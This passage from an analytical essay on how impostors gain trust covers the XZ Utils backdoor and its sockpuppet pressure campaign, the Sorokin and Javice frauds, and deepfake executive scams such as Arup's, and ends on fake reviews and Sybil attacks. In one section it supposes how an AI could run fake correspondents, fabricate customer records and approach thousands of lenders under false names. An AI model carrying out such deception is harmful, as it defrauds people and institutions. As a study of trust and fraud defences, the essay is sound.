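| 23 February 2024 | Tan adds the backdoor | almost 28 months |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund reports it | 29 months |

Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022 and the first malicious change to January 2024, so the exact timeline is open to dispute.

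In late April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was taking too long over one of Tan's patches. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's other patches. On 19 May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the program. Collin apologised for his slowness the same day and mentioned that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

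The complaints then became harsher. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Eight days later, Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

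Unknown accounts helped again once the backdoor was in place. On 25 March 2024, an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian, one of the most popular versions of Linux, to adopt the latest release of XZ Utils. Two more unfamiliar accounts supported the request the next day. When a Debian contributor objected to Jansen's approach, one of those two accounts replied that fixing the software mattered more than a policy debate. Debian updated on 27 March.

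Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor the next day. He had noticed over several weeks that logging in to some of his machines took too much computing power. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reports that a login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. Most of the affected systems were pre-release versions, and nobody has confirmed any use of the backdoor.

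Until then, Tan's standing had been growing. On 20 March, Collin had sent the Linux developers a patch adding maintainers for the XZ code, with the note "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer." Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of the program. Even after he traced the problem to Tan's account, he considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had been discussing supposed fixes with other developers. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended Tan's account and also suspended Collin's until 2 April.

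### What earned the trust

Collin needed help, and Tan provided it. In an email of 29 June 2022, Collin wrote that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer, but that the person would need the skills, the time and enough long-term interest.

Tan appeared to have all three. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, credits the account with over 500 patches to several projects. Przymus and Durieux found that most of Tan's work on XZ Utils was documentation and translation rather than code. Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's changes reasonably well, even complicated ones. Much of this was dull work that a tired volunteer would be glad to hand over.

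Some of Tan's work may also have been quick. Tan used a grammar checker to find typos, and Przymus and Durieux suspect the translations came from automatic tools or other projects, because Tan probably did not know so many languages. They expect such work to take even less effort with language models. AI agents were already approaching maintainers in 2026.

The apparent public demand for a new maintainer was probably fake. Kumar and Ens look like sockpuppets, false accounts that make their owner appear to have independent support. According to Cox, many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in stolen data, where long-used addresses often turn up. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reported that accounts using the email service Proton Mail had encryption keys created within days of their first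 posts, though an older account can have a new key because users can replace them. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens. None of this is conclusive, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts.

The mailing list was so small that a few people could seem like a crowd. Only 29 people had previously been active on it. Eight more appeared while Tan was gaining Collin's trust, and six of those were never active again.

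Cox thinks the pressure worked. It may well have hurried Collin, but he suggested a bigger role for Tan almost three weeks before Kumar called for a new maintainer. He already wanted help, and Tan was the one offering it. Without the later complaints, he might have made the same choice a few months afterwards. If so, the sockpuppets saved the attacker some time, but Tan persuaded Collin mostly through real work.

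### Real code, invented person

Tan did real work on XZ Utils. Przymus and Durieux counted only eight malicious changes, and Collin's page about the attack, *xz backdoor*, gives the same number. Collin still had to check almost three years of Tan's work to be sure that the other changes were not malicious. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Tan's apparently legitimate contributions are still in the program.

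Jia Tan, however, was probably not a real person. Tan had emailed Richard Jones, a Red Hat employee, to get the new version of XZ Utils into Fedora, another version of Linux. A month later, Jones wrote that Jia Tan and Hans Jansen were "almost certainly not real peoples' names", in a message quoted by Jerry James (2024) on a Fedora mailing list.

Tan's achievements were real, so checking them would not have exposed the deception. An ordinary impostor invents past achievements, and a call to a former employer might reveal that. Tan's record was good evidence that Tan could program, but not of what Tan would do once Collin relied on the help. Collin was in the position of the employer in Wolitzky's example. He could not have learned from another hundred harmless patches whether Tan was an honest volunteer or a patient attacker.

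The false name also meant that whoever was behind Tan had little to lose from the betrayal. Unlike a thief among New York's diamond merchants, they lost only an account and the time they had put into it.

Collin gave Tan access only to things hosted on GitHub, never to his main website or his own copy of the code. This made recovery easier because he could move the project back to a site Tan had never controlled. But it did not prevent the attack, because users relied on releases that Tan could publish alone.

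### Why nobody checked who Tan was

Open-source projects generally judge contributors by their work. A correct translation is useful whoever wrote it, and maintainers can inspect a change before accepting it. Asking for a passport would put off many honest volunteers, and a part-time maintainer could not easily tell whether the passport was real.

*Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an April 2024 article on the Linux news site LWN, calls the ability to give responsibility to strangers a strength of open source and points out that this trust has almost always proved justified. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, a 2024 discussion among Debian developers, Russ Allbery found it a sad irony that Collin had followed their usual advice to overworked maintainers, which is to add a co-maintainer and not hold up work for lack of time to check every detail.

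The rule works best for a single change that someone else will review. It works less well for choosing a maintainer, because a maintainer can make changes with less supervision.

Checking Tan's identity might have helped. Tan seems to have had no known employer or colleagues, and a request to speak to one might have scared off a lone attacker, though a government agency could probably have supplied people to pose as them.

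A personal recommendation is harder to fake. In the comments on the LWN article, one reader said that a virtually unknown person led zlib-ng, another compression project. He knew and trusted this person, but he asked how anyone who didn't know them could tell them from Jia Tan. Another reader suggested that a company that depended on XZ Utils could pay one of its employees to help Collin and vouch for that employee. This would put the company's own reputation at stake, but few small projects can count on such an offer.

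The attack has made identity matter more. At a July 2025 meeting on government software security, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants said that buyers of commercial software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that produced it. In both cases, they still wanted to know who had been involved. The person who became XZ Utils' second maintainer after the attack already had a long history with both XZ Utils and Gentoo, another version of Linux.

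### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* still described the person as unknown in July 2026. The LWN article says state support is a reasonable guess given the skill, patience and resources involved, but calls this speculation. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that nothing yet showed whether the culprit was a state, a criminal group or a single developer.

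Securelist suggests that a small team may have run the whole operation, that one person may have managed all the identities, or that Tan may have been a genuine volunteer whom others manipulated in early 2024. The malicious changes came from Tan's account at unusual times of day, which might mean that someone else was using it or that Tan was in a hurry.

A plan that began in 2021 or 2022 seems more likely than the third possibility, in which Tan earned the trust honestly and somebody else exploited it. If that were right, Kumar and Ens would have been pressing for a new maintainer by coincidence, which is hard to believe given how little trace they left elsewhere.

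Evidence of the attacker's location is weak. The developer Alejandro Colomar suggested that a few changes with unusual time zones showed Tan travelling to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that Collin had handled many of those changes, so they could carry Collin's time zone. Colomar later found a mistake in his own analysis using a script by Jacob Bachmeyer. The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, reported that a Chinese citizen had claimed responsibility in an online chat, but such a claim is weak evidence.

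### How much of the time was necessary

Collin was ready to share the project with Tan after eight months, which included a lot of waiting because Collin had little time to read patches. A faster programmer could have sent Tan's patches in a week, but Collin would still have had to read them, and a week of work would have shown little of the long-term interest he was looking for. Eight months may be close to the minimum for a project this slow, though a more trusting maintainer might have agreed sooner.

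The next six months mostly followed the project's schedule. Tan helped prepare a version planned for December 2022 and received more access along the way. There is little sign that Collin was still deciding whether to trust Tan.

Tan waited almost fourteen months after gaining direct access before adding the backdoor. Collin was convinced sooner than that, but the attacker may have needed the time to write the code, or wanted other developers to get used to Tan's releases. Przymus and Durieux also think the attacker timed the backdoor to catch upcoming releases of Debian and Red Hat's version of Linux. The wait left time for other work, and according to the LWN article, the same attacker was likely using other identities elsewhere.

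Debian's developers needed far less convincing than Collin had. They added the first compromised version to Debian's development branch two days after Tan released it, presumably because it came from XZ Utils, which Collin had maintained since 2009.

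## Anna Sorokin and Charlie Javice: impostors who won elite trust

Anna Sorokin and Charlie Javice won trust by lying about what they had, whereas Jia Tan won it with real work. Sorokin convinced fashionable New Yorkers that she was a German heiress, and Javice convinced JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, that her small company had more than four million customers. Many of the people they dealt with had good reasons to check these claims, and the money and lawyers to do so.

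### An heiress without a fortune

Sorokin spent her childhood near Moscow, where her father drove trucks, and moved to Germany as a teenager. She came to New York in mid-2013 for Fashion Week, while interning at *Purple*, a Paris fashion magazine. The internship paid about 400 euros a month, but through it she met well-known artists. She stayed in New York, called herself Anna Delvey and talked about opening a private arts club.

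In 2015, Sorokin met Michael Xufu Huang, a student and art collector, at a dinner party and asked to join his trip to the Venice Biennale. He paid $2,000 to $3,000 for her flight and hotel. When she didn't pay him back, he assumed she was absent-minded. He became suspicious in early 2016, after the restaurant where she held her birthday party asked him how to reach her because it couldn't charge her card.

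The rich people Sorokin asked to fund the club turned her down, so she tried lenders. An acquaintance introduced her to a lawyer at the large law firm Gibson Dunn, who introduced her to City National Bank and the investment firm Fortress. The *Statement of Facts* (Supreme Court of the State of New York, 2019), which prosecutors wrote before her trial, gives their account of what she sought and obtained.

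| Date | What she sought | How the other side responded | What she got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 November 2016 | A loan of about $22 million from City National | Found that she had too little cash flow to repay it | Nothing |
| 30 December 2016 | A loan of $25–35 million from Fortress | Asked for $100,000 towards its costs, then for a meeting with her Swiss banker | Nothing |
| 11 January 2017 | $100,000 from City National to pay Fortress | Relied on forged bank statements | A $100,000 overdraft |
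| April 2017 | Money from Citibank | Let her move money before her cheques bounced | $70,000 |
| May 2017 | A chartered flight to Omaha and back | Accepted her promises to pay | A trip worth about $35,400 |
| May 2017 | A holiday in Morocco | A friend paid, expecting her to repay it | A trip worth about $62,000 |

More bad cheques in August brought in about $8,200, for a total of roughly $275,000.

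Sorokin gave City National and Fortress the same forged statements, which appeared to show about 60 million euros in Swiss accounts. City National apparently didn't spot the forgery. It turned down a large loan because it wanted evidence of income as well as wealth, then relied on the statements for a small one. A director at Fortress noticed that her passport gave a Russian birthplace, although she claimed to be of German heritage. When Fortress pressed to meet her banker, she withdrew her application, five weeks after making it.

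Rachel Williams, a photo editor at *Vanity Fair*, was the friend who paid for the Morocco trip. She contacted other people who had lent Sorokin money and found that they had all heard different stories about Sorokin's parents. Williams then helped the police arrest Sorokin in October 2017, a little over four years after Sorokin arrived in New York.

In April 2019, a jury convicted Sorokin of most of the charges. The Independent's *Anna Sorokin trial* reports that it acquitted her over the $22 million loan application and the Morocco trip, so the table's account of those two remains an allegation. The judge sentenced her to 4 to 12 years in prison and, according to BuzzFeed News' *Fake New York Socialite Scammer "Anna Delvey" Has Been Sentenced*, ordered her to repay almost $199,000. Netflix paid her $320,000 for the rights to her story, more than prosecutors accused her of taking, though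 most of it went on restitution, fines and legal fees.

### Four million customers in four days

Javice used her real name and had a real company, but she invented most of its customers. She graduated from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and founded the company, Frank, in 2017 to help students fill in the federal financial aid form.

Frank on Fraud's *Headed To Jail. Judge Denies Charlie Javice’s Bid to Overturn Fraud Conviction* (2025) reproduces the clearest account of the fraud, Judge Alvin Hellerstein's ruling of 1 August 2025. Javice claimed that 4,265,085 students had opened accounts with Frank, giving their name, email address and phone number. Only about 300,000 had done so, and the larger figure was the number of people who had visited Frank's website.

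Frank made no profit, so its value to JPMorgan lay in those students. The bank had only 4 to 4.5 million customers in the student market and thought it could roughly double that number. It agreed to pay $175 million, about $41 for each customer Javice claimed and $583 for each one she had.

JPMorgan started its checks in early July 2021 and signed the deal about five weeks later, on 8 August. It asked to see customers' details, but Javice refused, citing their privacy. On 1 August, the bank asked to have Acxiom, a data company, confirm that the details existed. Javice and Olivier Amar, Frank's chief growth officer, called each other nineteen times that day.

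The next day, they asked Frank's chief engineer to generate data for four million users. He refused. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison* that he questioned whether it was legal, and Javice replied that they didn't want to end up in "orange jumpsuits". On 3 August, she turned to a college friend who taught statistics. He modelled 4.25 million artificial customer records on those of 293,193 real customers. Acxiom received the file on 5 August and confirmed the same day that every record had a name, an email address and a phone number.

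Javice and Amar also bought a list of 4.5 million real students for $105,000. JPMorgan asked for Frank's customer list in January 2022, and the two eventually handed over the list they had bought, along with a new version of the artificial data.

The bank sent a marketing email to the supposed customers in July 2022, eleven months after signing. Only 28% of the messages arrived, compared with the usual 98%. The bank fired Javice and Amar a few months later.

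A jury convicted Javice and Amar on 28 March 2025, after a six-week trial. In September, Hellerstein sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her and Amar to repay $287.5 million between them. Stempel (2026), in *US judge will not toss Charlie Javice conviction for defrauding JPMorgan*, reported that Hellerstein had refused them a new trial in March 2026 and that Javice had appealed against her conviction.

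Javice's lawyers argued that JPMorgan had checked Frank thoroughly and accused her of fraud only because it regretted the purchase after rules changed, according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. The jury rejected this argument, which is also hard to reconcile with the rush to create four million records.

### How endorsements build on each other

The first person to accept an impostor usually has little to lose. A magazine that takes on a cheap intern has no reason to ask about her trust fund. One of Javice's early advisers told Fortune (2025) that she was so young when they met that he required a parent's permission to advise her. She was promoting a project to help students start microfinance clubs, which make small loans to poor people. An adviser to such a project risks an hour or two of his time if he misjudges its founder.

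Later endorsers have more at stake, but they can point to the earlier ones. Sorokin's acquaintance led her to the lawyer, who led her to the lenders. Javice later made the *Forbes* "30 Under 30" list, according to Finance Magnates' *Forbes “30 Under 30” Alum Sentenced to 7 Years*, and then hired an investment bank to sell Frank. After the sale, JPMorgan became an endorser itself when it told CNBC that Frank had served more than five million students.

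A chain like this can look much stronger than it is. Suppose a careful check would clear 80% of real heiresses and 20% of fake ones. Someone who starts out thinking a woman is equally likely to be real or fake should be 80% sure she is real if she passes one check, and more than 98% sure if she passes three independent ones. But if the second and third people vouch for her only because the first did, their support adds nothing, and the figure should stay at 80%. If the first person never checked either, all three recommendations are worthless. This can happen without any of them lying or even being careless, because people rarely say how they came to trust someone.

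Visible wealth can also win trust. The Associated Press (2019) described Sorokin's $100 tips and celebrity company as reasons to believe her story. Such spending should be a good signal because a poor person can't keep it up, but Sorokin did for a while with other people's money. City National in effect paid for the evidence that reassured the next people she met. Fortress had spent about $45,000 of the bank's $100,000 on its checks and returned the rest to her, and she spent that within about a month on a luxury hotel, designer clothes and a personal trainer.

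An apparent rival bidder probably helped Javice in a similar way. American Banker's *Charlie Javice gets seven years for defrauding JPMorgan* reports that JPMorgan wrongly believed Bank of America was also bidding for Frank. Another bank's interest suggests the company is worth having, and it also makes a slow check riskier, since the rival might buy the company first.

Both women also benefited when people put off checking. Sorokin's hotel let her run up a bill of about $30,000 before managers realised they had no credit card for her. City National gave her the overdraft after she claimed selling her German assets would take too long. At least on the evidence in the court papers, haste explains the banks' decisions better than politeness does. Embarrassment probably mattered more among friends, since it is awkward to ask a supposed heiress to pay for a plane ticket.

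Warnings seem to have spread less readily than praise. Huang broke off contact with Sorokin in 2016, but City National still considered her for a loan that November. Many of her acquaintances barely knew each other, which gave her the freedom Burt attributed to brokers, until Williams began comparing stories. Frank's problems were easier to find. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reports that Frank settled a federal complaint in 2018 about misrepresenting its connection to the Department of Education, and that members of Congress complained about it to regulators two years later.

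### Why JPMorgan paid and Fortress did not

Sorokin's social success got her dinners, free travel and introductions. It also got her credit from people who usually work first and bill later. Prosecutors accused her of duping three large law firms but did not charge her with it, according to the ABA Journal's *Socialite grifter convicted, despite help from courtroom stylist*. Law firms that worked on her lease and loan applications had about $255,000 in unpaid bills, almost as much as the total losses in the criminal case.

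Sorokin had less success in getting large sums. The Real Deal's *Con artist who sought nightclub deal with Aby Rosen* (2019) reports that she almost signed a $40 million lease on a building for her club. But she needed a loan to pay the rent, and the landlord leased the building to someone else. The largest amount she got from a lender was $100,000, less than half a percent of what she had first asked for.

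JPMorgan, by contrast, paid $175 million for Javice's company after asking an outside firm, Acxiom, to check the company's central claim. The crucial difference was that Fortress wanted to talk to a banker in Switzerland, whom Sorokin did not control, while JPMorgan accepted a check on a file that Javice had supplied. Acxiom correctly reported that the file contained 4,265,085 complete records, but this was no evidence that any of them described a customer.

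Dealmakers told Fortune (2025) that JPMorgan could have exposed the fraud by testing a sample of the list. A small sample would probably have been enough. If 93% of the customers are fake, the chance that five records chosen at random will all be real is less than two in a million. The bank would have needed to contact the students, though, because a fake record can be as complete as a real one. American Banker reported that Hellerstein criticised the bank's "very poor due diligence" at the sentencing.

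Javice's social standing still helped her. A stranger with the same spreadsheet might not have got a meeting, and JPMorgan might have pressed them harder over the privacy excuse. Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, still supported her after her conviction and wrote to the judge asking for a lenient sentence.

### The impostors nobody hears about

Cases like these make fraud look easier than it is, because impostors who fail rarely make the news. They also make exposure look inevitable, because nobody can report on impostors who are never found out.

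Suppose 1,000 people pretend to be rich. Of these, 900 fail at the first awkward question, 60 get what they want and are never found out, and 40 succeed for a while and end up in court. Only one in ten succeeded, and most of those got away with it, but someone who knew about them only from court reports would see 40 impostors who all succeeded and all got caught.

The same problem affects estimates of how long it takes to win trust. Sorokin spent more than three years in New York before her first large loan application, but someone who gave up after six months or stopped after one undetected fraud would not appear in the record. Prosecutors also choose cases that they can prove and that involve enough money to justify a trial.

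The impostors' failures in these two cases are therefore useful. City National, Fortress and Sorokin's rich acquaintances all either refused her or asked a question she couldn't answer. Capital One also considered buying Frank, but it may not have withdrawn out of caution. American Banker reports that the bank dropped its $125 million offer on the day JPMorgan made its bid.

Impostors' own stories can be unreliable. Frank Abagnale claimed to have passed as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer while still very young, and his account became the film *Catch Me If You Can*, but later research found much of it untrue. His greatest success may have been persuading the public that he had fooled so many professionals. People who cite him as proof that confidence can get someone accepted anywhere are relying on a fraudster's word. The accounts of Sorokin's and Javice's deceptions are more reliable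 because they rest partly on bank records, text messages and witnesses whom defence lawyers could question.

### What an AI would have and lack

An AI couldn't have built Sorokin's social life, because it can't attend dinners or stay at a hotel in Marrakesh, and the friendships she exploited grew out of time spent together. It might have done better with the paperwork. Sorokin wrote to City National as an invented business manager, Peter Hennecke. When people became suspicious, she claimed he had died, then invented a replacement. An AI could run many such correspondents and keep their stories consistent, or it could pose as a banker the lender already knew.

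Javice's fraud depended less on physical presence than Sorokin's did. She joined one presentation to Capital One by telephone, and much of the evidence consisted of spreadsheets. An AI could have generated the false records without help from an engineer or a statistician, although it might have refused, as the engineer did. His refusal delayed Javice by about a day.

An AI would still lack legal personhood. It could not own property, sign contracts or answer for them in court, so it could not have owned or sold Frank. It would need a person or company to act for it, whether deceived, paid or willing. JPMorgan also had some reason to trust Javice because she would face prison if she lied. An AI openly dealing on its own behalf could not offer that assurance, so a careful bank would look for the people behind it.

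An AI, however, could keep trying after far more failures than Sorokin could. Each of her large applications took weeks and put her name at risk, whereas an AI could approach thousands of lenders under different names, at least until the lenders began warning each other. A success rate of one in a thousand would be hopeless for a single impostor but might be enough for an AI. The success rate therefore matters more for an AI than for a person, and we can learn almost nothing about it from famous frauds.

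## The Arup video call: using trust that belongs to someone else

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video call with what looked like his colleagues. The criminals only had to copy people he already trusted, whereas Anna Sorokin had to invent a fortune and Charlie Javice a customer base.

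### One call and fifteen transfers

The employee worked in finance. In mid-January, according to the South China Morning Post, he received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain and described a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video call with the supposed finance chief and several other staff, then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week.

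Hong Kong police said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions* quotes police superintendent Baron Chan as saying that the criminals had recorded the video in advance and that it involved no dialogue with the victim. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed them. According to Tech Monitor, Chan said the employee followed instructions because the people on the call "looked like the real people".

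The fraud ended when the employee contacted headquarters, about a week after it began, according to Business Insider India. Police received a report on 29 January and announced the case in early February without naming the company. They had made no arrests by then. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. According to Dezeen, it also said that the theft had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The criminals did not need to break into those systems, because the employee who sent the money had permission to make payments.

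### Why an impersonator needs no history

Anyone who receives a request for money has to decide whether the person asking is who they seem to be, and whether to do what that person asks. The Arup employee had settled the second question long before January 2024, because the finance chief had authority over him and people in such jobs routinely follow their superiors' instructions without coming to harm. An impersonator therefore only had to convince him that the request came from the finance chief. A stranger asking for HK$200 million would have had to earn his trust, which in Fudenberg and Levine's model can take hundreds of good results when the stakes are high.

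That test is often easy, because people who deal with each other regularly stop checking. Employees don't usually ask their manager for a passport before a meeting. This usually makes sense, since one of the main benefits of trusting someone is spending less time checking up on them.

Until recently, a familiar face on a video call was good evidence of identity, and the employee may have been relying on that. Suppose he thought the first message was equally likely to be real or fake. If only one fraudster in a thousand could imitate the finance chief on a call, seeing the right face should have made him 99.9% sure that the message was real. If half of fraudsters could do it, he should have been only 67% sure, which is far too low for a payment of that size.

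Looking harder is unlikely to help much. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekayla oluşturulmuş bir yüzü ayırt etmeyi öğrenebilir misiniz?* describes a 2026 study in which 45 adults tried to pick out the AI-generated face from a set of three. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The generated faces didn't depict real people, though, and people may be better at spotting a bad copy of a colleague.

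### Three billion dollars a year, mostly without AI

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a known business contact, such as a boss, supplier or lawyer. It ranks second to investment fraud in reported losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The averages below are reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

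| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses rose by 10% in 2025 but were only 3% higher than in 2023, so these figures show no sudden jump as voice cloning became cheap. Victims mentioned AI in 135 of the 2025 complaints, and those complaints accounted for about $30 million, or 1% of total losses, so most of the frauds seem to have worked without a cloned voice or face.

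The AI figure is probably too low because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI, a problem the FBI acknowledges in its discussion of investment scams. Attempts, at least, appear to be common. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of the security chiefs who responded reported at least one incident in the past year involving a faked voice on an employee's call, and 36% reported one involving faked video. These incidents may not have cost the companies any money.

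### Ministers, bankers and lawyers

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The senders tried to build rapport and then get into the target's personal accounts. Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported that the senders could use a captured account to approach the victim's contacts, who would have reason to trust a message from it.

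By December, the bureau had traced such impersonations back to 2023. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) reports that some impostors wanted money or copies of personal documents, while others asked about US policy or offered meetings with senior figures. One impostor imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted foreign and American officials. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) quotes an official cable saying that the campaign posed no direct cyber threat to the State Department, but that information people had shared with a third party could be exposed if the impostor compromised one of them.

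In February 2026, thieves took much more than Arup had lost from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The sources said Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a deal abroad. A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to pay, and €95 million left the bank within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

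Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities. They recovered about €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. The sources do not account for the remaining €6 million or so. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. He was chairman of a bank, so seniority and financial experience are evidently not enough to protect someone.

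In November 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men accused of a similar scheme. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) reports that they allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stole about $129 million. Employees first heard from a fake chief executive, who referred them to a fake lawyer. AI was only part of the alleged scheme, since prosecutors say one of the men played most of the British lawyers himself, using a handwritten script.

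These allegations allow a rough estimate of the success rate, which is rarely possible with famous frauds. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* lists six thefts totaling about $32 million, an average of $5.3 million each. At that average, the alleged $129 million would represent about 24 thefts. If the targets numbered 2,000 companies, the fewest that "thousands" could mean, the success rate was roughly 1%. Prosecutors tend to pick out large losses, so the true number of thefts is probably higher, but most attempts must still have failed.

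An AI system that approached far more companies would still need accounts to receive the money, and banks warn each other about suspicious accounts. In April 2025, an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to an account that the FBI had asked a bank to freeze after a different fraud the month before. That bank recognised the problem, and the city's bank was able to recall the transfer.

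### Until someone asks the real person

An impersonator typically gets a payment, a password or a piece of information. They cannot gain the kind of standing that Cosimo de' Medici had, because any goodwill they create belongs to the person they are imitating. If the fake finance chief had given the Arup employee excellent advice, the employee would have thought better of the real finance chief.

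The impersonator also loses the borrowed trust as soon as somebody checks with the person it belongs to. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that the target mentions the secret deal to the real executive, or to a colleague who would know it was false. The impersonator then has a 48% chance of lasting a week and a 4% chance of lasting a month. Bigger demands usually involve more people, which raises the daily risk. Fraudsters insist on secrecy to lower that risk. In Coleman's terms, they are trying to cut the target off from the closure of his workplace, where colleagues who compare notes would soon discover the fraud.

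Even brief access can do lasting harm, because a diplomat who tells a secret to the wrong person can't take it back. Stolen money is sometimes easier to recover. In 2025, the FBI and its partners tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 incidents of various kinds of fraud, and froze 58% of it. That figure covers only cases that victims reported in time for a freeze to be worth trying.

Some impersonations last for years. The Justice Department has accused insiders at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company of keeping a departed employee on the books and collecting the salary from August 2020 to May 2025. Nobody consulted the real employee, and the accused could influence the records that would have shown the departure. When they finally recorded it, human resources in Malaysia asked for an exit interview. The accused allegedly recruited someone to play the employee, and human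 resources then asked for a video call. The alleged fraud lasted almost five years because the company only had to keep paying a salary it was already used to paying. A sudden request for a promotion or a large transfer would have drawn attention to the absent employee.

According to the FBI, thousands of North Koreans have tried to get remote computing jobs at foreign companies under false pretences. Those who are hired can also last longer than a fake finance chief, but their employers expect work in return for a salary, so, much like Jia Tan, they have to be useful to stay trusted. The New York scheme ran for more than a year and a half, but only by moving from one company to the next.

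### Calling back, and what it costs

The usual defence is to confirm a request through a second channel that the target already knew. An employee who gets a video call from the finance chief can hang up and ring the number in the company directory, which reaches the real finance chief even if the face on the call was faked.

The second channel has to be independent of the first. At Fideuram and in the New York scheme, the target got confirmation from the same fraudsters, who were also imitating a lawyer. PJ Media's *The Boss Was Fake. So Was the Lawyer* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that two voices can belong to one deception, so ringing a number the caller has supplied is a weak check. Similarly, the support of Sorokin's later endorsers added little if they had all relied on the first.

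Someone who was not on the call can also help stop a fraud. Ynet's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* reports that an employee at a New York investment firm had already authorised a payment of $2.85 million when another department blocked it. Staff in that department had not just spoken to the man who sounded like the chief executive.

Shared memories are another possible check. In 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed a voice imitation by asking about a book the real person had recommended, a case that ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* mentions. The impostor could copy the voice but had not been part of that conversation. This check works only if the impostor could not have read the answer in an email or message, and a real executive with a bad memory might also fail it.

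Checking takes time, although good measurements of the cost are hard to find. Suppose a company makes 2,000 large payments a year, and confirming each one takes two people ten minutes at $60 an hour. That costs $20 per payment, or $40,000 a year. Checking then pays for itself if it prevents one average loss, by the FBI's figures, every three years. If the company checks only the 200 payments that go to new accounts, the cost falls to $4,000 a year, and preventing one such loss every thirty years is enough.

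The awkwardness of ringing back is harder to estimate. The employee is in effect telling a superior that his word is not enough. PJ Media argues that companies must support staff who delay a payment to check it, even when the request turns out to be real. Managers also have to accept the delay when they are the ones in a hurry. A company that follows the rule will occasionally miss a genuine deadline because the chief executive was asleep and could not confirm the request.

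## Fake reviews and accounts bought in bulk: reputation made from false identities

Suppose a kettle has 20 genuine reviews that average 3.5 stars. If the seller adds 20 false five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.25. He can invent the reviewers or pay real people to write what he wants. Unlike the criminals who robbed Arup, he doesn't have to imitate anyone in particular.

Raising the average of n genuine reviews from a to t takes n(t − a)/(5 − t) false five-star reviews. The kettle needs 10 to reach 4.0 and 40 to reach 4.5. If it had 2,000 genuine reviews, it would need 2,000 false ones to reach 4.25. Each false review therefore raises the average most when there are few genuine reviews, as there always are for a newcomer.

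### Why a network cannot count its members

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many false identities in a system that counts each as a separate party. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, in practice, a computer network cannot prevent this without a central body to vouch for identities.

One computer can test whether two strangers are separate machines by setting a task that a single machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. This works only if all machines are about equally powerful. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 members. The tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine to solve a puzzle under one name after another, without limit.

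Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. Suppose each newcomer needs 20 members to vouch for it. Once an attacker has 20 false identities inside, those identities can vouch for any number of others. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can get in under many names. It presents one name to the first 20 members, another to the next 20, and so on. In a network with 10,000 honest members, it ends up with 500 names, each vouched for by 20 honest members.

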